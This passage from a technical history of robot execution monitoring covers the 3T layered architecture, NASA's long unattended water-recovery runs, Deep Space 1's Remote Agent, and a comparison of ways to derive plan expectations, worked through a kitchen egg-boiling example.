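The planner selects a RAP by its result, so a programmer can rewrite the RAP without changing the planner. If no RAP has a success test for an effect the planner wants, the omission shows up as an error when the programmer defines the planner's action, before the robot has moved. But the matching compares only statements, so it can't show whether the event in step 3 detects the robot's arrival.

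That event is the only part of the chain that uses a sensor. Suppose it occurs when the arm is within 10 centimetres of the site, but the arm's magnet works only within 5. The event, the success test and the planner's record, one in each layer, will all indicate that the robot has arrived, but the attaching step will fail.

### Attaching to the hull

The RAP for the attaching step has the success test that the robot has docked at the site. Like the package for opening a door, it has two methods:

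| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The hull is ferrous, so a magnet will hold | The hull is not ferrous |
| Steps | Approach the site, then attach with the magnet | Approach the site, then attach with the gripper |
| Explicit wait | Until the robot has docked at the site | Until the robot has docked at the site |

In both methods, the wait pauses that branch of the task until the skill manager reports the docking event. When the report arrives, a memory rule records that the robot has docked, and the success test finds this record.

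Because matching is by name, small slips matter. In the package that Bonasso and colleagues printed in 1995, the success test refers to a ship, while the task and its waits refer to a site, and nothing specifies which ship. Taken literally, the test would accept an old record of docking with any ship, and the interpreter would skip the task. The 1997 version refers to the site throughout.

Events in 3T can also latch, holding a report until the sequencer collects it. The sequencer takes tenths of a second per cycle and might otherwise miss a contact that lasted 20 milliseconds. With latching, the sequencer does not have to respond within a fixed time. But a latched report shows only that a condition occurred, and the condition may have ended since. If the magnet touched the hull and slipped off before the interpreter's next cycle, the memory rule would still record that the robot had docked.

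The printed RAP has no time limit, so if the magnet never caught, the branch would wait indefinitely, like the robot with the sledgehammer. The time limits in Firby's revision would prevent this. A programmer could attach one to a whole RAP or to a single primitive action.

Time limits at different levels have to be compatible. If one attempt to attach may take 60 seconds and the whole RAP has a limit of 90, a second attempt might get only 30 seconds. A timeout also doesn't show whether the magnet has missed the hull or is holding firmly while the docking sensor is broken. In the second case, the interpreter would try to attach a robot that was already attached.

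### Predicting a failure before it happens

AP had its own execution monitor, which took its facts from the RAP memory. It checked whether the preconditions of the coming steps held, whether each arm or robot was still available, and whether the plan was on schedule. AP kept the earliest and latest possible start and finish times for every step and adjusted them as the work progressed.

The monitor could also look ahead. According to Elsaesser and Slack, whenever an observation changed a fact in the plan, the monitor carried the new fact forward through the situations the planner had predicted. It rechecked the preconditions of later steps and recalculated some of their effects. If a later step would lack something it needed, the monitor could predict the failure while there was still time to act.

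Unlike a success test, AP's monitor could warn the kitchen robot that it was using its last match to warm the milk, provided that the memory included the number of matches left. After the robot lit the first burner, the monitor would carry the fact "no matches" forward to the step that lights a burner for the egg and find that the step could not work. The milk would still be warming, so the robot could keep that burner lit and boil the egg on it.

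This change of plan is close to what Elsaesser and Slack call a "minimal repair wedge". AP assumes that most of a plan is still usable. It removes the smallest number of steps that depend on the failed one and inserts others that achieve the same subgoal differently. In the kitchen, AP would replace lighting the second burner with moving the egg's pot to the first. Elsaesser and Slack argue that such repairs need less computation than a new plan and are closer to how people think. SIPE had repaired its plans in a similar way. AP's monitor could also skip steps that events had made unnecessary.

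How early a warning came depended on how the programmers connected the planner and the sequencer. In the simplest connection that Bonasso and colleagues describe, AP's monitor reads the RAP memory only when the sequencer has run out of goals. A fact that ruins a later step could therefore go unread until the current step was over. The group had also designed a version in which the planner and sequencer would edit the task list at the same time, but had not built it by 1995.

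AP could sometimes deal with a problem before the plan began, using what its designers called counterplanning. It looked for ways a person, another robot or nature might undo a condition the plan relied on. In Elsaesser and Slack's example, a door must stay open during a repair. The planner finds that somebody could close it and adds a step to post a notice asking people to leave it open. The notice makes this less likely, but the robot still needs an event to detect whether the door has been closed.

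### Choosing a layer for each job

Bonasso and colleagues drew on their projects for four criteria, which they called preliminary, for deciding which layer should handle a given part of a task. These criteria also help decide which layer should do a check.

One criterion is time, since the layers' cycles range from milliseconds in the controller to tens of seconds in the planner. A check that must stop the robot before a collision belongs in a skill, but a slow computation such as path planning does not, because it would delay other skills that depend on it. A 3T programmer could request that a skill run at a certain frequency, but the skill manager could not interrupt another skill to guarantee it. None of the team's tasks had needed the guarantee.

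Another criterion is the amount of data a check needs. Skills can quickly pass each other images, sonar readings and the positions of moving targets. The channel between the skills and the sequencer is narrow and mostly carries commands to switch skills on or off and reports of events. A check that needs a whole image should therefore be a skill that reduces the image to a small result. The narrow channel makes it easy to run the layers on separate computers, but it also prevents the sequencer from verifying a skill's result. If a vision skill mistakes a reflection for a burner flame, the sequencer receives the same event as it would for a real flame and has no image to examine.

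The layers also differ in the functions they already provide. The RAP interpreter is good at choosing between methods, so a skill full of special cases may work better as several small skills and a RAP that selects one. If a RAP starts to search ahead, allocate resources or choose an arm, that work probably belongs in AP.

The remaining criterion is how easily people can change the code. To alter a parameter inside a skill, the programmers had to recompile the skill manager, which often meant shutting down the whole robot system. They could edit RAPs and planning operators while the robot was running. A limit that a human operator may want to adjust, such as how close counts as "arrived", is therefore easier to change if the RAP passes it to the skill.

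### Robots that ran 3T

Two of the main applications ran without the planner. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, a mobile robot looked for a person wearing a shirt of a particular colour, approached, cropped the face from its camera image and used a neural network to identify the person. Its skills could signal nine events, including "found colour", "no colour", "at colour" and "lost colour", so the sequencer could respond to a lost target without waiting for a time limit. The nine included an event for reaching a goal location but none for failing to reach it, so detecting a stuck robot would have needed a timeout or some other signal.

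The researchers tested this robot's recovery by showing it the colour it was looking for and then hiding it. The robot stopped, investigated, and resumed its search when it could not find the colour. In some runs it searched for up to four colours over 30 or 40 minutes, using its memory to avoid places it had already searched. These tests are good evidence that the sequencer could recover when a target disappeared, but they do not show whether it could recover from mistaken identity, because the neural network would still return an answer when it was wrong.

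Chip, the University of Chicago's robot, picked up trash from the floor and put it in bins. It kept each piece in view while approaching it, so that it could correct errors in its movement and in its first estimate of the piece's position. A separate module recorded which parts of the floor Chip had cleaned and which pieces it had seen but not yet collected. Over many trials, Chip picked up hundreds of pieces and ran for several hours without difficulty. Bonasso and colleagues do not report how many pieces it dropped or missed, or how often it detected these failures.

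MITRE's office robot used all three layers. One of its jobs was to go and check whether the service elevator was available. The planner worked out a route, and the skills had separate events for a blocked hallway and for the end of a hallway. That avoided the ambiguity of Firby's signal "I cannot move forward". If a hallway was blocked, the planner looked for another route and checked that the new plan would still meet its deadlines. If the detour was too long, the robot abandoned the errand and returned to report its failure.

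The most thorough test of recovery took place in a simulation of a three-armed robot on a space station, again with the planner. While the robot was working, users could introduce failed attachment points, failed arm joints and faulty grippers. The layers divided up the responses according to how much of the plan a fault affected:

- If an attachment point failed, the robot found out when it tried to attach. The RAP then chose another point from a list.
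- If an arm failed, the RAP switched to another arm, and the planner changed the arm assignments for later tasks.
- If a recovery took extra time, the planner adjusted the schedule for the remaining sites.
- After more serious failures, the planner abandoned a site, and after enough of them it abandoned the whole plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

When the substitute attachment point was also convenient for the next job, the planner sometimes detected this and left out the next move, so the recovery saved work.

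These trials show that information about a fault could reach the layer that needed it. But the simulator offered only certain kinds of fault, and the RAPs already contained responses to them, so the trials could not show how the robot would deal with a fault that nobody had anticipated.

The team then moved the planner and RAPs, almost unchanged, to a real facility with two arms mounted on movable towers. Within two weeks, two people could command the arms from RAPs. Within a month, the facility, which people had previously operated by remote control, was replacing station components under the planner's direction. But the hardware failed in ways the software could not handle alone. Bonasso and colleagues reported in 1995 that they moved control from the planner to a human supervisor working with the RAPs. The supervisor could restart the skills and run the current RAP again after a hardware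 failure, which they describe as critical to completing several missions.

The same account calls the lessons from these projects qualitative. Its clearest claim is that the team could give a robot a new task much faster than with subsumption, because they only had to change the RAPs or planning operators. The demonstrations show that the architecture worked on very different machines and that programmers could reuse much of it. But none of the accounts gives the share of failures that the robots detected, so it is unclear whether naming effects in every layer improved detection.

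### Is failure a special kind of outcome?

The designers of these systems disagreed about how a program should handle the result of an action. Some wanted to describe each possible outcome and let the program respond to whichever one occurred, while others wanted to mark one outcome as normal and treat the rest as failures.

Suppose the kitchen robot tries to light the left burner and the right one lights instead. If the goal is to have the pot over a flame, the robot can treat this as a new situation and use a method for moving the pot to the right burner, without labeling the outcome a failure. Bonasso and colleagues defend RAPs on these grounds, arguing that the line between failure and non-failure becomes "very fuzzy" as tasks become more complex, and that requiring programmers to draw it can be a burden.

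They were responding to a three-level French design. In *Plan execution monitoring and control architecture for mobile robots*, Noreils and Chatila (1995) divided a robot's functions into modules, such as those that process sensor data or send commands to the motors. The design's control level resembled RAPs, but its notation distinguished failures from other outcomes.

Gat made a similar choice in ESL (Execution Support Language), which grew out of the code he had written for Alfred. ESL is a set of extensions to Lisp, with features that a programmer can combine freely. It recognises a "nominal" result for an action and treats every other result as a failure, so a programmer can attach one response to all failures. In the kitchen, that response might be to shut off the gas, whether the wrong burner lit, the igniter was wet or the knob came off in the gripper. It would work even if nobody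 had foreseen the last of these, because the robot only has to detect that the nominal result is missing.

Gat describes a trade-off between ESL and the more restricted notation of RAPs and PRS. The restricted notation suits an automated planner, which has to reason about what a procedure will do. ESL is more convenient and easier to extend, but harder to analyse. Much of this difference arises because ESL is part of a general programming language, and would remain even if ESL treated failures like any other outcome.

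Gat's grouping of RAPs with PRS also needs some qualification. Myers writes in *A Procedural Knowledge Approach to Task-level Control* that goals in the original PRS succeeded or failed, and that the result affected what the program did next. She considered this unsuitable for continuous activities such as following a wall. Her smaller version, PRS-Lite, which ran on the robot Flakey, dropped the distinction. PRS-Lite could instead hold up a task until a behaviour had met its goal to a chosen degree. For example, Flakey might need to face a certain direction precisely for one task but only roughly for another.

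PRS-Lite has no built-in concept of failure, but people added one in the programs they wrote with it. In one of Myers's examples, Flakey plans a route and starts to follow it, while a separate monitor waits for a variable called "failed-execution" to become true. Any routine that runs into difficulty sets this variable. The monitor then stops the routine that follows the route, and the program makes a new plan.

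RAPs had moved in the same direction. In Firby's revision, a programmer labels each event that can end a primitive action as a success or a failure, and an expired time limit always counts as a failure. A RAP's success test also singles out one condition as desired. In practice, the dispute was more about who should define failure, and what should happen by default when an outcome has no matching response, than about whether a program should recognise failure.

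Simmons's Task Control Architecture (TCA) offered a third way of organising the code. Simmons argued that uncertainty about robots and their surroundings makes it extremely difficult to design a reliable system from the start. He recommended beginning with plans that work in normal situations, then adding monitors and exception handlers (routines that run only when something has gone wrong) as new problems appear. *Structured control for autonomous robots* (1994) describes planning components for normal situations and added reactive behaviours with explicit limits on when and how they become active. Simmons's walking rover and office robot both used this method and travelled long distances among obstacles.

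This method keeps the ordinary plan readable and lets programmers learn from each failure, but the first robot to meet a new problem may have no response to it. Bonasso and colleagues object that TCA keeps knowledge about failure only in branches added to the normal task tree. 3T divides the work among its layers, so that skills absorb small variations in the surroundings, RAPs handle variations in routine activities, and the planner deals with shortages of time and resources. Bonasso and colleagues base this argument on their experience with 3T, and do not report a trial of both designs on the same robot with the same faults.

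### Effects that no layer names

All of these methods depend on some part of the software detecting the outcome. A default response to failure runs only if a check shows that the normal result is missing, and an exception handler runs only if a monitor detects the exception. In 3T, the check is usually an event, which the sequencer activates because a RAP refers to it.

The planner's descriptions include effects that may never have a corresponding event. The purpose of AP's operator for lifting a bulky object is to hold the object, but the operator lists three effects: the robot holds the object, the object no longer rests on anything, and the surface it stood on is clear. In the 1995 account, AP finds a RAP by matching a step's purpose. If the RAP's success test omits the step's other effects, the RAP can succeed without any check on them. A later step might then rely on the surface being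 clear when part of the object has broken off and is still lying on it.

In *Robust execution monitoring for navigation plans*, Fernandez and Simmons (1998) tried to detect more unexpected problems. They arranged monitors in layers, from general ones that respond to many kinds of trouble to specific ones that detect a known problem quickly. For a robot driving down a hallway, a general monitor might check only that the robot is getting closer to its destination. It would catch a failure whose cause nobody had listed, as long as the failure slowed the robot down, but would miss any damage the robot did while still making good progress.

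On the space station, unloading an item could involve unfastening bolts and changing tools two or three times. Suppose a bolt drifts away while the robot is unloading a camera. When the robot finishes, the success test is true and the planner marks the task complete. If no operator, RAP or skill refers to the loose bolt, the controller has no event to signal, and nothing prompts the sequencer or the planner to look for it.

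## Long unattended runs in life support and on Deep Space 1, 1996 to 2003

The robots that ran 3T worked for a few hours at a time, which was too short for pumps to wear out or sensors to drift. The architecture had a longer test at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where it controlled life-support equipment for weeks and then months. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery (2003), in *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System*, describe four of these runs:

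| Test | Length | What 3T did |
|---|---|---|
| 1995: one man, with a chamber of wheat supplying his oxygen | 15 days | Monitored the crop's climate and nutrients and issued warnings |
| 1997: four people, with wheat recycling the air for one of them | 91 days | Moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between crew, crop and tanks, and scheduled planting, harvests and waste burning |
| From 1999: a water processor that used bacteria | 450 days | Controlled the processor with the bottom two layers only |
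| 2001 to 2002: a complete water recovery system | 16 months | Controlled four linked subsystems |

The last system turned urine, shower water and other waste water into drinking water, and had about 200 sensors and actuators. Bacteria removed organic compounds and ammonia, and high-pressure membranes filtered out inorganic compounds. An evaporator recovered more water from the leftover brine, and a final stage removed the remaining traces of contaminants.

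The software ran unattended for 6,684 of the test's 6,768 hours, or about 98.75%, although an engineer checked the data every six hours, often from another building or from home. Bonasso and colleagues put the downtime at about six hours a month, but their totals give about nine.

### What each layer watched

Each subsystem had its own group of skills, which converted raw signals into pressures and pump speeds, kept a tank at its middle level by adjusting a pump, and signalled events such as a valve reaching its commanded position. The sequencer ran the procedures and the automatic shutdowns. For example, if the pressure in one of the bacteria's tubes rose too high, the software switched off that tube's pumps and issued a warning. The test engineers did most of the deliberator's work themselves.

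The RAP for turning a valve avoids two weaknesses of the packages for doors and docking. It has a time limit, and its success test uses the valve's position, which a skill reads from the valve's own signal lines.

Some commands had effects that no sensor measured directly. To save money, the project chose pumps that did not report their speed, so the software had to infer from tube pressure whether a pump was running. One gauge served eight tubes, and the evidence would arrive three to five minutes after a command. The engineers accepted the delay because an undetected failure could not build up enough pressure in that time to open a relief valve.

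A shutdown could spread through the plant without a message or a plan, because each subsystem only had to monitor its own inputs. If the membrane stage stopped, the evaporator ran out of brine and the final stage ran out of water, so both went into standby. The tank that fed the membranes began to fill, and the skill that controlled its level slowed the bacteria's feed pump until the pump stopped.

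### Faults that took weeks to appear

The equipment was slow even when new. A valve took three or four seconds to turn, and the evaporator's heaters needed five minutes to warm the air. As the months passed, devices took several seconds longer to respond, which the engineers called "activation drift". The time limits assumed that devices would respond as quickly as they had when new, so waits began to time out, causing false alarms about equipment that still worked.

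Pressure gauges, flow meters, a blower and the main membrane pump all deteriorated during the test. The symptoms came and went, and for about six months neither the water team nor the programmers had enough experience to tell hardware faults from software faults. They diagnosed these problems by adding tracing code and studying the results.

Other problems did not show up in any single action, because every valve and pump could pass its own check while the water slowly deteriorated. The software cleaned the membranes every eight cycles, or about every 36 hours, and the water tended to get worse during the last two cycles. After more than a week and a half of trials, the team settled on cleaning every four cycles.

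The logs stored readings every five minutes, but a cleaning took no more than four, so many cleanings did not appear in them. The skills broadcast their data every 15 seconds, so the programmers wrote a detector that checked those broadcasts for the membrane pump running in reverse and added a yes-or-no flag to the next log entry.

Staff sometimes purged the bacteria's tubes by hand, which lowered the pressure and could trigger a shutdown. The programmers added a flag that suppressed the shutdown but not the warning. A timer removed the flag after 20 minutes, so the protection came back on even if staff forgot about it. Gat's rule that a controller's stored information must expire has the same purpose.

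Midway through the test, an engineer asked whether 3T's top layer could take over another manual job, clearing the tubes that a thickening film of bacteria kept blocking. Staff had been clearing them with bursts of air, coming in at night and on weekends, but they sometimes forgot. The programmers built a scheduler that compared each tube's pressure with its limit every hour and chose which tube to clear. Eventually air alone could not clear a few of the tubes and staff had to help, but Bonasso and colleagues believe the bacteria would not have lasted through the second half of the test without the scheduler.

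### When the monitoring software stopped

The most damaging failures were in the control system. In spring 2000, during early trials of the first two subsystems, a faulty power supply began resetting the computers that controlled the bacteria's pumps, and each reset stopped the pumps. The bacteria could survive for only five or six hours without circulating water, so when a reset came after the last check at about 11 p.m., staff found the colonies dead in the morning. Regrowing them after the first failure took two weeks.

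The water team put people on watch around the clock. It later disconnected both subsystems from the software because it judged that a pump was less likely to fail than its controller. The programmers replaced the power supply, but the watch continued until the software caught a real pump failure.

A second fault appeared about every six weeks. A corrupted data packet would crash the sequencer, and its unread messages would pile up on a server until, after about an hour, the server crashed and crashed the skills too. The pumps and valves then stayed at their last settings. Once, a pump emptied its tank and pushed air into the final stage's filter beds, which staff had to repack by hand. Another time, the membrane stage emptied a tank and drew in air, which ruined the membranes.

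The programmers responded by giving each group of skills a watchdog timer. If five minutes passed without a message from the sequencer, the skills put their subsystem into a safe state, for example by turning off the heaters. They did this long before the server was due to crash, so the crash would leave safe settings in place. The timers protected the plant from network failures for the rest of the test.

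After the redesign, the controller monitored the sequencer, which reversed the usual arrangement. But this kind of watchdog detects only when messages stop, so it would not react if the sequencer kept sending them while running the wrong procedure.

Power failures and hardware faults stopped the plant about 30 times, so the programmers also had to handle restarts. They had the sequencer save the plant's state every 30 seconds and use it to find its place after a restart. Each valve or pump routine still checked the device before sending a command, so outdated saved data was less likely to make the software skip a step that still needed doing.

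### The Remote Agent

In May 1999, a different layered system controlled parts of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technology. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe the software, called the Remote Agent, and its three main parts:

- **The planner** turned goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, into a schedule. This took 50 to 90 minutes on the spacecraft's computer.
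- **The executive**, written in Gat's language ESL, broke the scheduled tasks down into commands and carried them out.
- **Livingstone** worked out the state of the hardware and suggested repairs.

The executive could "lock" a condition that a task needed, such as a switch being on. If Livingstone reported that the switch had gone off, the executive interrupted the tasks that depended on it and tried to turn the switch back on. If the executive could not do so in time, it put the spacecraft into standby and requested a new plan. Like the events in Firby's revised RAP system, a lock protected a condition only while a task needed it.

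### How Livingstone judged an effect

In 3T, an event from a skill was usually enough for the sequencer to record an effect. The Remote Agent made this judgement a separate job. Its engineers gave Livingstone a list of possible modes for each component, with a rough description of how the component behaves in each one. A switch, for example, could be on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off or "unknown". Livingstone used these models as follows:

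1. It received a copy of every command that the executive sent to the hardware.
2. It combined the command with its previous estimate to predict each component's new mode.
3. It worked out what the sensors should show if the prediction was right.
4. Separate monitoring routines reduced the actual readings to categories. A current of 0.3 amps, for instance, became "non-zero".
5. If the categories fitted the prediction, Livingstone reported the predicted modes to the executive.
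6. If they did not, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that fitted the readings, and reported that instead.

Livingstone tried the most likely combinations first. When one contradicted the readings, Livingstone stored the conflict and ruled out other combinations that contained it. PLANEX had saved time similarly by skipping every kernel that contained a failed fact.

A simplified example shows why Livingstone had to analyze several components together. Suppose the executive sends a command to turn off the camera, but the switch's sensor still reads "on". A second sensor measures the camera's current.

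| Explanation | Current is non-zero | Current is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is working | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| The switch is stuck on | Fits | Fits only if the current sensor has also failed |
| The switch sensor is stuck on | Fits only if the current sensor has also failed | Fits |

If parts fail independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, an explanation with one failure is about 1,000 times as likely as one with two. Livingstone would therefore diagnose a failed switch in the first case and a failed switch sensor in the second. A success test that read only the switch sensor would give the same result in both cases.

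The "unknown" mode fits any behaviour, so Livingstone could diagnose a component as failed even if nobody had foreseen how it would fail. For known failures, it used the same models to find the most efficient way to reach the state the executive had requested. It passed actions back to the executive one at a time and checked the result of each.

Engineers could write these rough models before they had exact figures for the hardware, and small changes in the hardware seldom made the models wrong. But a system that relied on such broad categories could miss gradual wear of the kind that caused problems in the water plant. If a pump slowed by 1% a week, its speed would stay in the "normal" category until it crossed a threshold.

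### Four simulated faults

The experiment began on 17 May. Since the team could not count on anything breaking during the test, it fed the Remote Agent false readings that imitated four faults:

| Simulated fault | Response |
|---|---|
| The camera's power switch was stuck on | Repeated attempts to turn it off failed, so the planner made a new plan with the camera left on |
| A device on the data bus stopped communicating | The executive reset the device's connection |
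| A sensor failed | Livingstone identified the sensor as the faulty part |
| A thruster valve was stuck closed | Livingstone narrowed the fault down to two valves, and the executive switched to a control mode that worked whichever one had failed |

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compares the sensor fault to a warning light in a car, which can come on because of a problem with the engine or with the light's own sensor. According to JPL, the Remote Agent found the correct response to all four faults.

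The thruster case shows that a diagnosis only has to be precise enough to choose a repair. But the test had the same limit as 3T's space-station simulation, because the models already included a mode for each of these faults.

### The engine that stayed on

Around 7 a.m. on the second day, the ground team realised that the Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. Telemetry showed that the software was still running but its plan had stopped advancing. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The team sent the executive some low-level commands to gather information, then ended the run.

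By late afternoon the team had found the cause. The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. Because a safeguard was missing, two threads could interfere with each other if they ran in a particular order, and each then waited for a signal from the other. This had never happened in ground tests, despite thousands of opportunities.

The executive was responsible for detecting when a task had gone wrong, so when it stalled, it could not react to the late engine shutdown. The Remote Agent's components also sent regular messages to show that they were still running, but such messages do not show whether a plan is making progress. A watchdog like the water plant's, which any message would reset, could have missed this failure for the same reason. To catch it, a separate program would need its own record of when the engine should be off,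 a role that people on the ground filled for Deep Space 1.

The team's expectations could also be wrong. On the first day, the planner on the spacecraft searched much longer than a supposedly identical copy on the ground, which worried the team. The copy turned out to have a different file of target asteroids, and the spacecraft's planner was working correctly.

The team wrote a fix for the stalled threads, but the project's managers decided not to send it because there had been too little time to test it. Instead, the team prepared a six-hour run overnight to cover the remaining objectives. During that run, on 21 May, a message about the ion engine never reached the Remote Agent, so Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state became wrong. Sending the readings again at regular intervals would have corrected the estimate, but the team had left this out of the experiment. The error was harmless.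 SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* reported that the test did not depend on thrusting that day, because the Remote Agent had already started the engine earlier in the week.

### One model or several?

The planner, the executive and Livingstone each had their own model of the spacecraft, written in a different language. Bernard and colleagues found that learning how the software commanded a single subsystem, such as the camera, required talking to three people. In *A Unified Approach to Model-Based Planning and Execution*, Muscettola, Dorais and colleagues argued that encoding one requirement in several forms raised costs and made the system less reliable, because discrepancies were hard to track.

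The kitchen robot could develop this problem as its burner aged. If the planner allows ten minutes for water to boil and the sequencer allows eight, both limits are ample while the burner is new. Once boiling takes nine minutes, the sequencer reports a failure even though the step is on schedule in the plan. A programmer who corrects one time limit also has to find the other.

Estlin, Volpe and colleagues (2001), in *Decision-Making in a Robotic Architecture for Autonomy*, made the same criticism of three-layer designs and added two more. Fixed layers prevent the use of a planner for small decisions or an executive for large ones, and planners had become fast enough to make the planner and executive less distinct. Their alternative, CLARAty, was developed at JPL for planetary rovers. It combines the planner and executive in a Decision Layer, above a Functional Layer that controls the hardware.

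In CLARAty, the software for each piece of hardware also contains the model that predicts what resources the hardware will use. Before scheduling an arm movement, the Decision Layer can request an estimate of the battery power the movement will need, in more or less detail depending on the time available. The planner therefore does not need its own simplified copy of the battery model, which could fall out of date.

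The first version removed only some of the duplication, because its planner and executive still had separate representations and the software copied changes between them. It also needed a rule for which of them should respond to a problem. If a rover strayed from its path, the executive would deal with it as long as the drive could still finish close to its planned time. Otherwise the planner would rearrange the later steps.

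Muscettola and colleagues went further in an early form of IDEA (Intelligent Distributed Execution Architecture), in which planning and execution share one model and one database. The database holds the plan as a set of timelines. Each entry on a timeline is a procedure with permitted ranges for its inputs, results and finishing time. For example, a robot may recharge its battery only if the charge is between 10 and 20 units, so an earlier step has to measure the charge.

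When a procedure ends, a small program called the plan runner checks that the results and the finishing time are within their permitted ranges, and the database updates the rest of the plan. Before the next procedure starts, the plan runner checks that the plan meets the model's requirements for that procedure. If either check fails, a planner has a fixed time to repair the plan. It can use that time to put the robot into a safe standby state while it works on a longer solution. The plan contains the expectations that the monitor checks, so nobody has to write them a second time.

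One argument for separate models is that each suits the speed of its layer. On Deep Space 1, the executive had to respond to events within four seconds, while the planner needed most of an hour or longer. Muscettola and colleagues acknowledged this argument, and also that separate models had let the team build the Remote Agent largely from existing technology.

Keeping models separate can also limit how much else a change affects. When the Remote Agent's programmers learned late in the project how the flight software actually worked, they had to change the executive's procedures but typically not the planner's models. This supports keeping different levels of detail apart, though it does not justify storing the same fact twice. GMV's *European Robotic Goal-Oriented Autonomous Controller (ERGO)*, which describes a later European project, notes that most autonomous space systems have used three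 layers.

A shared model also makes it easier for a plan and its monitor to contain the same mistake. If the model omits that lighting a burner uses up a match, neither the planner nor the monitor will account for the falling number of matches. If two people wrote separate models, one might include the match that the other forgot, but the difference would help only if somebody compared the models before the robot ran out of matches.

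## Which effects to watch, and for how long, 1998 to 2018

When the planner and the executive share one model, programmers don't have to write each expectation twice, but the model doesn't specify which of its many facts the robot should check. Programmers had often made this choice case by case. From the late 1990s, several groups looked for general rules that would let a program choose the checks for any plan.

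Fritz traces the question to the 1986 program by Doyle, Atkinson and Doshi that added sensor checks to a finished plan. They listed four considerations: how uncertain a fact is, whether later actions depend on it, how important it is, and how easily the robot could recover if it turned out to be false. According to Fritz, by 2005 researchers had focused mostly on dependence, and nobody had a satisfactory answer to the whole question. Dependence is the easiest of the four to compute because the plan already contains the information. The others require someone to estimate probabilities and the consequences of being wrong.

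### Five sets of expectations for one boiled egg

*Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) compares several ways to derive expectations from a plan. The paper is about goal reasoning agents, programs that can set themselves new goals when something unexpected happens. But its definitions of expectations suit any robot whose actions have preconditions, additions and deletions, as Shakey's did.

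The kitchen plan shows how much the choice matters. This version has one extra step, fetching the egg from the fridge.

| Step | Preconditions | Additions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill the pot | | Water in pot | |
| 2. Set the pot on the burner | | Pot on burner | |
| 3. Light the burner | Gas on | Burner lit | |
| 4. Fetch the egg | Egg in fridge | Egg in gripper | Egg in fridge |
| 5. Boil the egg | Water in pot, pot on burner, burner lit, egg in gripper | Egg cooked | Egg in gripper |
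| 6. Serve the egg | Egg cooked | Egg on table | |

At the start, the gas is on, the egg is in the fridge and the radio is playing. The goal is to have the egg on the table. In the formulas below, preᵢ, addᵢ and delᵢ are the preconditions, additions and deletions of step i, and n is the number of steps. After step i, the robot could check any of these sets:

- **Immediate expectations** are the effects of the step that has just ended and the preconditions of the next one: addᵢ ∪ preᵢ₊₁.
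- **State expectations** are the complete predicted state of the world: sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ − delᵢ) ∪ addᵢ, where s₀ is the starting state.
- **Informed expectations** are all the effects accumulated so far: eᵢ = (eᵢ₋₁ − delᵢ) ∪ addᵢ. The formula is the same, but e₀ is empty, so facts from the starting state never enter the set.
- **Regression expectations** are the facts that the rest of the plan and the goal still need: rᵢ₋₁ = (rᵢ − addᵢ) ∪ preᵢ, where rₙ is the goal. These are Shakey's kernels.
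- **Goldilocks expectations** use the same backward formula, but start from eₙ, all the accumulated effects of the finished plan, instead of the goal.

After the boiling step, for example, the regression set contains only "egg cooked". Before that step, it contains the four preconditions of boiling instead. Before the fetching step, "egg in fridge" replaces "egg in gripper".

The table shows each set at two points in the plan, and the total number of facts the robot would check if it checked after each of the six steps. For simplicity, it leaves out checks that deleted facts have become false.

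| Expectations | After lighting the burner | After boiling the egg | Total checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Burner lit, egg in fridge | Egg cooked | 11 |
| State | Water in pot, pot on burner, burner lit, egg in fridge, gas on, radio on | Water in pot, pot on burner, burner lit, egg cooked, gas on, radio on | 34 |
| Informed | Water in pot, pot on burner, burner lit | Water in pot, pot on burner, burner lit, egg cooked | 19 |
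| Regression | Water in pot, pot on burner, burner lit, egg in fridge | Egg cooked | 17 |
| Goldilocks | Water in pot, pot on burner, burner lit, egg in fridge | Water in pot, pot on burner, burner lit, egg cooked | 24 |

### The missing pot and the lit burner

If a robot checks only immediate expectations and someone takes the pot away while it is lighting the burner, it discovers the problem just before the boiling step, as with Lascarides's action monitoring. The other four sets of expectations all include the pot, so a robot checking any of them would discover the problem before leaving for the fridge.

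Once the egg is cooked, the regression set no longer includes the pot's position, so the robot carries on if someone moves the pot. State, informed and Goldilocks expectations all produce a mismatch, even though the rest of the plan doesn't depend on where the pot is. State expectations would also produce a mismatch if someone turned off the radio.

Informed expectations have a different gap, because they leave out conditions that the plan's own steps did not create. No step put the egg in the fridge, so if someone ate it while the robot was filling the pot, the robot would not notice and would go on to light the burner. A robot checking regression expectations would notice as soon as the pot was full, if it could see into the fridge.

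Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that every kind of expectation except immediate expectations guarantees that the goals hold when the plan ends. In their example, an agent must switch on several beacons while an opponent switches some of them off again. An agent using immediate expectations can finish with a beacon off. They make an exception for informed expectations when a goal was already true at the start, since no action produced it. The guarantee also depends on correct observations.

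According to the same comparison, agents using state expectations were consistently better at reaching their goals in experiments than agents using immediate expectations. Agents using informed expectations also reached all their goals, with less sensing than those using state expectations. Of the four kinds of expectation that carry the guarantee, regression needs the least sensing and state the most, and the kitchen totals follow that order.

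None of the five sets of expectations would reveal that the burner was still on after breakfast. No step deletes "burner lit", so state, informed and Goldilocks expectations still contain it when the egg is on the table. They would instead produce a mismatch if a person correctly turned the burner off.

The result changes if the boiling routine ends by turning the burner off and its description lists this effect. If the knob slips and the burner stays on, a robot checking immediate expectations detects the failure straight after the boiling. State, informed and Goldilocks expectations include "burner off" until the end of the plan, so a robot checking any of these would also detect somebody turning the burner back on during serving. A robot checking regression expectations would miss both problems unless the goal also required the burner to be off.

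If the routine turns the burner off but the programmer omits this from the description, the three sets containing "burner lit" produce a false alarm every time the routine works. The reliability of a long list of expectations therefore depends on the accuracy of the action descriptions used to generate it.

### Plans without a stated goal

Regression looks like the best choice in the kitchen, but it needs a goal and a complete plan. Many planners are hierarchical. They start from a task such as "make breakfast" and use stored methods to break it into smaller tasks. They don't require anyone to specify what should be true at the end, so regression may have no goal to start from.

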